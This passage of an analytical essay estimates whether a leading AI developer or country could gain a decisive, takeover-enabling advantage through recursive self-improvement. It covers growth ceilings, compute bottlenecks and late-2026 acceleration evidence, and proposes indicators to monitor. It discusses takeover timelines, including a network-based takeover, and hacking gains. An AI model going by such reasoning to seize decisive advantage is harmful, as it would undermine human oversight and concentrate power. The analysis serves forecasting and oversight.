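A ceiling makes the leader's advantage temporary, because the follower keeps improving after the leader has stopped. Suppose both developers are on the same path, the follower is L months behind, and the leader's last ρ-fold gain before the ceiling took u months. The leader was then at 1/ρ of the maximum u months before it levelled off. The follower reaches that point L months after the leader did, and until then the leader is at least ρ times as capable. After the leader levels off, the decisive ratio therefore lasts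 for

L − u

Suppose the leader has a six-month lead over the follower. If the leader's last tenfold gain before leveling off took two months, the ratio between them stays above 10 for four months after the leader levels off. If that gain took five months, the ratio stays above 10 for one month. If it took more than six, the ratio is already below 10 when the leader levels off.

The leader can use its advantage only if the time available is at least W. Four months is enough if W is one month, but not if it is three years. Faster growth can't solve that problem, because the time remaining after the leader reaches the ceiling is never longer than its lead. A leader that needs three years and is six months ahead must have passed the decisive ratio at least two and a half years before it reached the ceiling.

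Growth would probably slow gradually rather than stop abruptly, but this changes the result very little. On a standard S-curve where each early tenfold gain takes two months, a leader six months ahead keeps a more than tenfold lead over the follower until about 4.1 months after the leader reaches half of the maximum.

The ceiling also limits the ratio. If the follower's software can become at most five times as efficient as it is now, the leader's software can be at most five times as efficient as the follower's. A leader with more chips can have a larger ratio in effective compute, and it keeps the part of its advantage that comes from chips after the follower reaches the software ceiling. With twice the chips, the leader in the first example has ten times the follower's effective compute for 4.6 months after levelling off, and twice as much from then on.

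### Chips for experiments

Whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold the loop back depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Computing power became much cheaper over those years while researchers became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu looked at how strongly companies responded. The elasticity of substitution measures this response as the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If it is above 1, more AI labour can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually limits research.

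The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for computing power. The second estimate replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

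The same data can give opposite answers about whether computing power and researchers are good substitutes. Suppose wages double, the price of a calculation falls tenfold, and the largest models come to need 100 times as many calculations. Relative to a researcher's wage, a calculation is now 20 times cheaper, but a full-size experiment is five times more expensive. Suppose the company also spends a larger share of its budget on computing power. If research depends on the number of calculations, the company has switched to the cheaper input, as one would expect with good substitutes. If it depends on full-size experiments, the company is spending more on an input that has become more expensive, which suggests that this input has no substitute.

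The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments nearly constant, so it isn't surprising that the number doesn't seem to respond to prices. The first estimate also falls to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

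AI could also ease this bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a researcher can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but a leader whose AI kept getting better at it could go on improving for longer.

### Gains that need larger training runs

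Some algorithms are much more useful in large training runs than in small ones. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring the loss. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they didn't test still left the total below a hundredfold.

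Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes whose value grows with the size of the training run. Developers replaced LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with the transformers behind today's language models, and they corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, their advantage is 352-fold, and the better balance multiplies efficiency by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the gains that the researchers can account for.

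The extrapolation is long, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for improvements that grow with scale and found them negligible. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the new evidence conclusive, at least against the usual assumption that an algorithm is worth the same at every scale.

They illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which capability is

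min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, and then capability stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. A leader with a fixed stock of chips would hit this ceiling, and a follower with the same chips would catch up as soon as its own algorithms were good enough. Doubling the chips would raise the ceiling fourfold, so the competition would turn from algorithms to chips.

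But developers might not have found algorithms that suit large training runs if they hadn't kept making their runs larger. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different improvements. They also wouldn't have to start with small models. A developer that had 2023's computing power but still used LSTMs would have got the full 352-fold gain by switching to transformers, without buying more chips.

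If one change accounts for most of the gains, progress is much lumpier than Hanson expects, which would favour a leader that secretly found a successor to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an improvement could look unimpressive in small experiments, or even make small models worse, so a developer with few chips might never discover its value.

Their results also cast doubt on the growth rates behind estimates of λ/β. The efficiency of a particular type of transformer appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, simply because training runs get larger, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. If past efficiency gains partly reflect growth in chips, a loop with a fixed stock of chips would be weaker than the estimates suggest.

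### Data and the tasks left to people

Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from better data. They think that filtering the data for the first stage of training gives a one-time boost, while AI could help produce data for the later stages, for example by designing practice tasks. A leader that exhausts the one-time gains first would lose its advantage as the follower makes the same gains, but it could keep improving if its AI produces good training data, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

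In Tadepalli's model, each halving of the share of tasks left to people raises the maximum research output about sixfold. A leader that has automated 95% of its research tasks could therefore do up to about six times as much research as a follower that has automated 90%. To get the full sixfold advantage, the leader needs enough computing power to run the additional AI researchers.

Suppose the leader's chips can run enough AI to do the work of nine researchers for each human one. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, the leader is making full use of its people and chips, and has ten times its original research capacity. Automating the last 10% adds no capacity unless software also becomes more efficient, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the real limits could be tighter.

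### Narrow gains and growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues predict should be strongest where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and weaker in designing new architectures. If the low-level code running on the chips already achieves 50% of the chips' potential, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the past gains came from a new architecture. A leader could therefore go through a growth spurt and still run out of easy improvements before its ratio to the follower reached 10.

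A lead in software efficiency may also produce a much smaller lead in a broad ability such as military planning. If planning ability rises with the square root of software efficiency, a leader whose software is 100 times as efficient as the follower's is ten times as good at planning. If it rises only with the tenth root, the leader is just 1.6 times as good, and would need software ten billion times as efficient to be ten times as good. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the link between efficiency and ability could weaken as software improves, for example if data for messy real-world tasks runs short.

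A narrow advantage could still be dangerous if it includes hacking. A computer can often check whether a hacking attempt worked, so hacking may improve along with software efficiency even if military planning doesn't. Narrow progress could also become broad suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning while in use.

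### Davidson and Houlden's estimates

Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress a software explosion could produce before it reached the limits. They ran many simulations, each with a different combination of three inputs:

- Full automation of AI research initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast.
- The return to research, λ/β, is between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software can still become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) before it reaches its limits.

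Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the last input amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

These figures convert easily into the time the leader has to act. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, grows at a steady rate for a year, and then stops.

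| Progress compressed into one year | Time for each tenfold gain | How long a ratio of 10 lasts after the leader stops | How long a ratio of 1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 months | 2 months | Never reached |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |

If a tenfold advantage in effective compute is decisive, even making three years of AI progress in one year would give the leader enough time for a takeover that takes one month.

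How far software is from its limits is the most speculative input. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a co-author explains that they asked various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the estimates. He accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations assume, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

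Whether the leader reaches a decisive ratio, however, often depends less on exactly how far growth can run than on how fast it runs. Even the lowest figure, a millionfold improvement, leaves plenty of room for a ratio of 1,000. The range would also allow the 60-billion-fold improvement that a barely superlinear loop needed in an earlier example, though that loop took more than 15 years to achieve it.

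### Burtsev's finite frontier

Burtsev shows how a loop can pass its threshold, amplify its own gains for a while, and then drop below the threshold again. He measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale that ends at a limit X, and assumes that without the loop, the rate of progress is proportional to

(1 − x/X)^b

where b determines how sharply research gets harder. The hardening rate, σ, is then b/(X − x), which grows without bound as x approaches X. His reproduction number, χa/σ, therefore becomes

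R = χa(X − x) / b

As long as the recursive gain, a, stays finite, R must fall below 1 before capability reaches the limit.

In his main scenarios, X is 1, b is 2, and the share of the gain that survives the development process, χ, rises from one half towards 1. When a is 3, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 when capability is a fifth of the way to the limit, and falls below 1 at about 30% of the way. When a is 15, R stays above 1 until capability is about 87% of the way to the limit, so human-level AI (at 50%) and superintelligence (at 80%) both arrive while the loop is still amplifying its gains.

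| Scenario | Recursive gain a | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the other parameters to produce different kinds of growth, so the table isn't a forecast. It does show that a stronger loop can shorten the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence much more than it shortens the time to human-level AI.

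In the rapid transition, a leader six months ahead reaches superintelligence about 18 days before the follower reaches human level. The follower becomes superintelligent less than six months later. With the 11.8-year interval, the two developers would go through nearly the whole transition together.

A new architecture or scientific insight could also move the limit. Suppose a is 3 and capability is 90% of the way to the old limit, so R is only 0.15. If a breakthrough doubles X, R jumps to 1.65 and the explosion starts again. This gives the leader another chance to pull away, but a follower that makes the breakthrough first and keeps it secret may take the lead.

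Burtsev also considers what happens if software improves faster than anyone can build the hardware to run it. For illustration, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective compute as human-level AI, and that the available supply grows by about 28% a year. If the supply is already eight times what human-level AI needs when that AI arrives, hardware doesn't delay the scenario with the 11.8-year interval. Under the same assumptions, though, the 0.45-year interval of the rapid transition would stretch to about ten years. The faster the software loop runs, the more likely it is that a hardware shortage will delay the leader long enough for the follower to catch up.

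### When software gains run out

A leader that reaches the limits of software can still design better chips, build more of them and automate the rest of the economy. Forethought argues that these slower loops could eventually become very fast even if a software explosion stalls. It expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a broader explosion to spread power across many countries and industries.

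Outside software, research needs laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula that gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. By this formula, a leader with ten times as much AI labour as the follower but equally good laboratories would have five times the follower's research effort. The leader could use this smaller but still large advantage to build better factories and robots before the follower's software caught up.

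Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage this way without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can replace human workers, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth could then keep speeding up, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. (Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.)

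In Forethought's equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and a rival bloc has the other 40%. When the country's output has grown 18-fold, it is ten times the bloc's. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the country's output would stay at 1.5 times the bloc's.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. It suggests that AI could raise the United States' share that far, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country can make advanced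 chips alone, so cutting off trade would be expensive, but Forethought thinks a country might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance.

The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that technology spreads. The leading country has to invent everything, while others can copy its methods, train models on the outputs of its AI and reverse-engineer its robots. The leader's own companies would also help them, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States and American AI companies could make a lot of money by, for example, helping German factories build better robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the version it thinks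 most likely, an American-led bloc extends today's export controls on chips.

A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks will become rare once AI has replaced human researchers, because no people will know the important secrets and human spies will have no research jobs to take. This is a good argument about secrets inside a laboratory, but it doesn't cover products, since a rival can still get hold of a robot sold abroad and take it apart.

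A single company would have much less time. Forethought imagines one that gains a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts nine more months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Forethought estimates that soon after AI reaches human level, physical capital would take about a year to double, although it later added that a software explosion could shorten that time.

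In the four months that remained in the first example, the company would have to double its capital every two weeks. A country that starts with a quarter of the world's capital would have to triple it to match the rest of the world, even if the rest didn't grow. To do that in the same four months, it would have to double its capital every 11 weeks. If capital takes a year to double, tripling it takes 19 months. A six-month software lead would run out long before then, so the country would also need a lead in factories or chips, or a way to stop its rivals from catching up.

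Local opposition could slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Even a country that outgrew everyone else would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Forethought suggests it could make its advantage permanent by seizing unclaimed resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of those resources would keep its share after losing its technological lead.

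## A worked assessment with figures from late 2026

Nobody can measure the decisive ratio ρ or the time needed to act, W, so we assume that ρ is 10 and W is one month, as for a takeover that runs entirely through computer networks. The leader is whichever of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has the best models. Its followers are the next-best of these laboratories and the developers of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. The leader's advantage is decisive only if it holds against both.

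### The lead in time

Sebastian Raschka, a language model researcher, scores every model on one fixed version of a benchmark index and looks up how long ago a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. It had been 64 days behind at its release. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so any single reading depends on how long ago the best open model was released.

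The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 scores 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

Other estimates of the general gap mostly fall between these two. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla also calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open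 models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates lasted, open models would catch up in about a year. The rates probably won't last, because a follower that advances partly by copying has less to copy as it gets closer.

The leading laboratories are even closer to one another. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. If one point is worth about 17% more effective compute, Google was behind by a factor of 1.6. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174. That put it five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, or a factor of about 2.2 in effective compute, but OpenAI now has the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

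Results in mathematics also help to estimate the best laboratory's lead over the second. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve a certain logic problem. OpenAI released its AI's refutation on 26 October. Anthropic dates the core of its own, which an internal Claude model found without human input, to 16 October. If one laboratory were a year ahead of the other, they would be unlikely to solve such an old problem within weeks of each other. But the dates also depend on when each company set its models to work on the problem, and one company's model might have been able to solve it in July. Three months is therefore a reasonable guess for the lead, and it may well be too high.

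### Why public gaps mislead

All these gaps except the mathematical one compare models that the public can use. A self-improvement loop runs on the best model a developer has, released or not. If each developer holds its models back for some time, the real lead is

L = public gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased when METR reported on the company on 5 November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So Anthropic had held the first of them for at least three months. If a leader holds its models for four months before release and the follower holds its models for one, a three-month gap between their public releases means a real lead of six months. If both wait four months, the real lead is three months, and if only the follower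 waits, the apparent leader may be behind.

OpenAI also has unreleased models. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's record of training progress includes one that improves on GPT-6.2. Nobody outside the companies can compare the two sets of unreleased models, so the calculation below uses both a three-month and a six-month lead.

### Pace, and the ratio it gives

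By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the efficiency of AI algorithms grows somewhere between threefold and tenfold a year (a few estimates are lower). If efficiency grows by a factor of G a year, its doubling time in months is

D = 12 × ln 2 / ln G

Threefold annual growth gives a doubling time of 7.6 months, and tenfold growth gives 3.6 months. Much of the spread comes from what people count. The training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5-fold a year, but this excludes gains from later stages of training.

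A three-month lead then gives a capability ratio of 1.3 to 1.8, and a six-month lead gives 1.7 to 3.2. To reach a ratio of 10, the leader would need to be 12 months ahead at the faster pace or 25 months ahead at the slower one, and no estimate of the lead is close to either.

These ratios assume that both sides have equal computing power, but countries differ widely. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If each country pooled its entire share and China were three months behind in software, the American advantage in effective compute would be roughly 9 to 13. The United States still plainly can't dominate China, partly because neither country pools its chips, most of which serve customers. Overcoming nuclear deterrence would also require a ρ much higher than 10.

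### What the November measurements add

The range for efficiency comes mostly from older data, and two sets of figures published in November 2026 suggest that progress has sped up since.

The first comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to estimate a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

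The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

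The second set covers pretraining at OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. METR calculated from these data in November that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

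The multiplier is large partly because the earlier rate was small. As thezvi observes, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through post-training and the shift to models that reason before they answer, and log-perplexity doesn't capture either. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

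Multiplying 1.9 by 7 would be a mistake, as would applying either number directly to the growth of efficiency. They describe different companies and stages of training, and each is measured against a different past baseline. A rate of fall in perplexity also doesn't convert into a doubling time, because perplexity has an unknown floor, and near that floor a small further fall can represent a large gain in intelligence.

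The AECI figure can understate the speedup in algorithmic progress, because benchmark scores reflect chips as well as algorithms. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, threefold from chips and threefold from algorithms. If it now grows twice as fast, it grows 81-fold a year. METR is confident that training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so chips still supply a factor of three, and algorithms have to supply 27. Algorithmic progress is then three times as fast as before, although the index is rising only twice as fast. Some of the higher estimates of efficiency growth may already include part of the acceleration, though, so multiplying them by two or three could count that part twice.

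At the tripled pace, a leader with a three-month lead would have a ratio of 2.3. Doubling the pace of tenfold growth would give a ratio of only 3.2. The ratio reaches 10 if the lead is also six months, but that requires the most extreme value of every input.

### A tenfold speed-up, kept private or shared

Now suppose that AI research becomes ten times as fast and that the leader is three months ahead. At the upper figure of tenfold growth a year before the speed-up, capability would then double every 11 days.

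If only the leader speeds up and the lag stays at three months, the leader is 2^(3/0.36), or about 316, times as capable as the follower. If both developers speed up, the lag shrinks to nine days in proportion to the doubling time, and the leader remains 1.8 times as capable as the follower.

The private case assumes that the follower continues at the old pace for three months, reaches the level at which the leader sped up, and then speeds up in the same way. During those three months the ratio climbs from 1.8 to 316, passing 10 after the first month. If the follower learned the leader's methods after that first month and sped up too, the ratio would stay at 10. If it never sped up, the ratio would pass 1,000 before the end of the fourth month.

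The table shows other speed-ups for the same three-month lead.

| Speed-up | Private, from threefold growth a year | Private, from tenfold growth a year | Shared, from tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 times | 3.0 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 16 | 316 | 1.8 |

A tenfold private speed-up is decisive at ρ = 10 in either column, but a fourfold one is decisive only if efficiency was already growing tenfold a year.

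Copying could keep even the tenfold private speed-up from becoming decisive. In the equation for a follower that copies, the ratio settles at 1 + Δ/d, where Δ is the difference in growth rates, here about 20.7 per year, and d is the catch-up rate. The ratio never exceeds 10 if d is at least 2.3 per year, which means that copying alone would close half of a fixed gap every 3.6 months. Nobody knows whether followers can copy that fast while the leader keeps its best models private.

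Without copying, the leader's advantage would last long enough even if software can improve only a millionfold before it reaches its limits, which is the lowest figure that Davidson and Houlden use. The leader would reach those limits in about seven months, and the follower would come within a factor of ten of it less than two months later. The leader would therefore have at least a tenfold advantage for about eight months, far longer than the one month it needs.

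### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

A tenfold speed-up is far more than the twofold one METR found, so it matters whether the acceleration will sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rises by about 9% per ECI point, below the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. The November data seem to be a reason to revise that estimate, because the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

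The complication is that research compute probably rose as well. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but experiments use chips too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more experiments. The argument uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

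(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the rise and the extra chips for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for chips.

Tadepalli's split depends on how much a company gives up to get extra computing power. If the losses rise steeply as it diverts chips from training and from its customers, the company will divert fewer, and AI deserves more of the credit. The basic objection is still sound, because a loop is self-sustaining only if it speeds up without a growing supply of chips.

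The Jones model provides a rough test. Suppose the pace of progress rises by a factor S while staff and research chips grow by a factor X. The growth in inputs alone would multiply the pace by X^λ. Over that range of capability, the growth rate would have risen with fixed inputs only if

S / X^λ > 1

If the pace has doubled, inputs triple in a year as they usually have, and λ is 0.5, the result is 2 / 1.73, or 1.15, so the loop seems to pass. But S should include only the part of the acceleration that came from AI. With METR's figure of 80%, S is 1.74 and the result is almost exactly 1. With Tadepalli's 44%, S is 1.36 and the result is 0.78. METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3, gives results from 0.7 to 1.4 even with AI's share fixed at 80%. If λ is 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, the loop fails in all of these cases, because even a threefold acceleration would only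 match the effect of tripled inputs.

The November data therefore make it more likely that the loop is close to the threshold, but they don't overturn the September estimate. They also make Naam's estimate, which implies a product of only 0.1 to 0.2, less plausible, at least for Anthropic.

Evidence from OpenAI points to a weaker loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Progress is fast, but people remain central to the work. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's compute and, separately, how much of its headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. By Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of its compute slows a team by about 15%, and losing 40% of its people slows it by about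 25%. If the researchers' answers are right, research with the agents is only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would be without them.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, estimating that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. The OpenAI question seems better because it makes people weigh the agents against something they value.

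OpenAI also attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. A change of method can speed up progress without a loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

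Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had met the threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

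The statement is a forecast by people who have seen the redacted data, so it deserves some weight. But it concerns a company policy threshold that Anthropic could meet without a self-sustaining loop. It also doesn't bear on whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI.

### What to watch

On these figures, no developer has a decisive advantage. To gain one from a three-month lead, the leader would need a private speed-up of at least fourfold. The table lists the measurements that could change this conclusion.

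| Indicator | Late 2026 | Value that would change the verdict | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the next laboratory, including unreleased models | Probably three months or less | 12 months at tenfold growth a year, or 6 months at twice that pace | An evaluator with access to several developers |
| Doubling time of efficiency | 3.6 to 7.6 months | 27 days with a three-month lead | The developers |
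| Research productivity gained per ECI point | About 9% | 15% | The developers, from randomized trials |
| Acceleration due to AI, divided by the effect of growing inputs | 0.7 to 1.4 if λ is 0.5 | Clearly above 1 | METR, if developers disclose staff and research compute |
| Lag of open-weight models | 3 to 7 months | Still three months after the frontier's pace has quadrupled | Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute or Raschka |

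The lag of open-weight models is the easiest of these to misread. If the frontier has sped up, a constant lag means that those models haven't sped up with it, even though the lag looks reassuring on a chart.

The third indicator depends on the ECI, and benchmarks of this kind may become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, had horizons between $0 and $3,300 on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. If the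 horizon reached the millions of dollars that a large research project costs, companies could replace much of their human research with AI, and the September estimate would be out of date.

Spending records would also help. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, although the company's own costs are presumably lower. The most favourable of the older estimates puts the loop's threshold at the point where running AI researchers takes up half of all research spending. OpenAI could publish that share now, and it already argues that laboratories should have to report indicators of recursive self-improvement.

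Companies' own summaries aren't enough to measure the acceleration. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The lead between laboratories is even harder to measure from such reports, because Anthropic publishes an index and OpenAI publishes a loss on its own code, which can't be compared directly. An evaluator could instead run the same private tests on every developer's best internal model on the same day each quarter. Two or three rounds would show how far apart the laboratories are and whether the others share the leader's speed-up. To avoid helping anyone catch up, the evaluator could publish only the gap in months.
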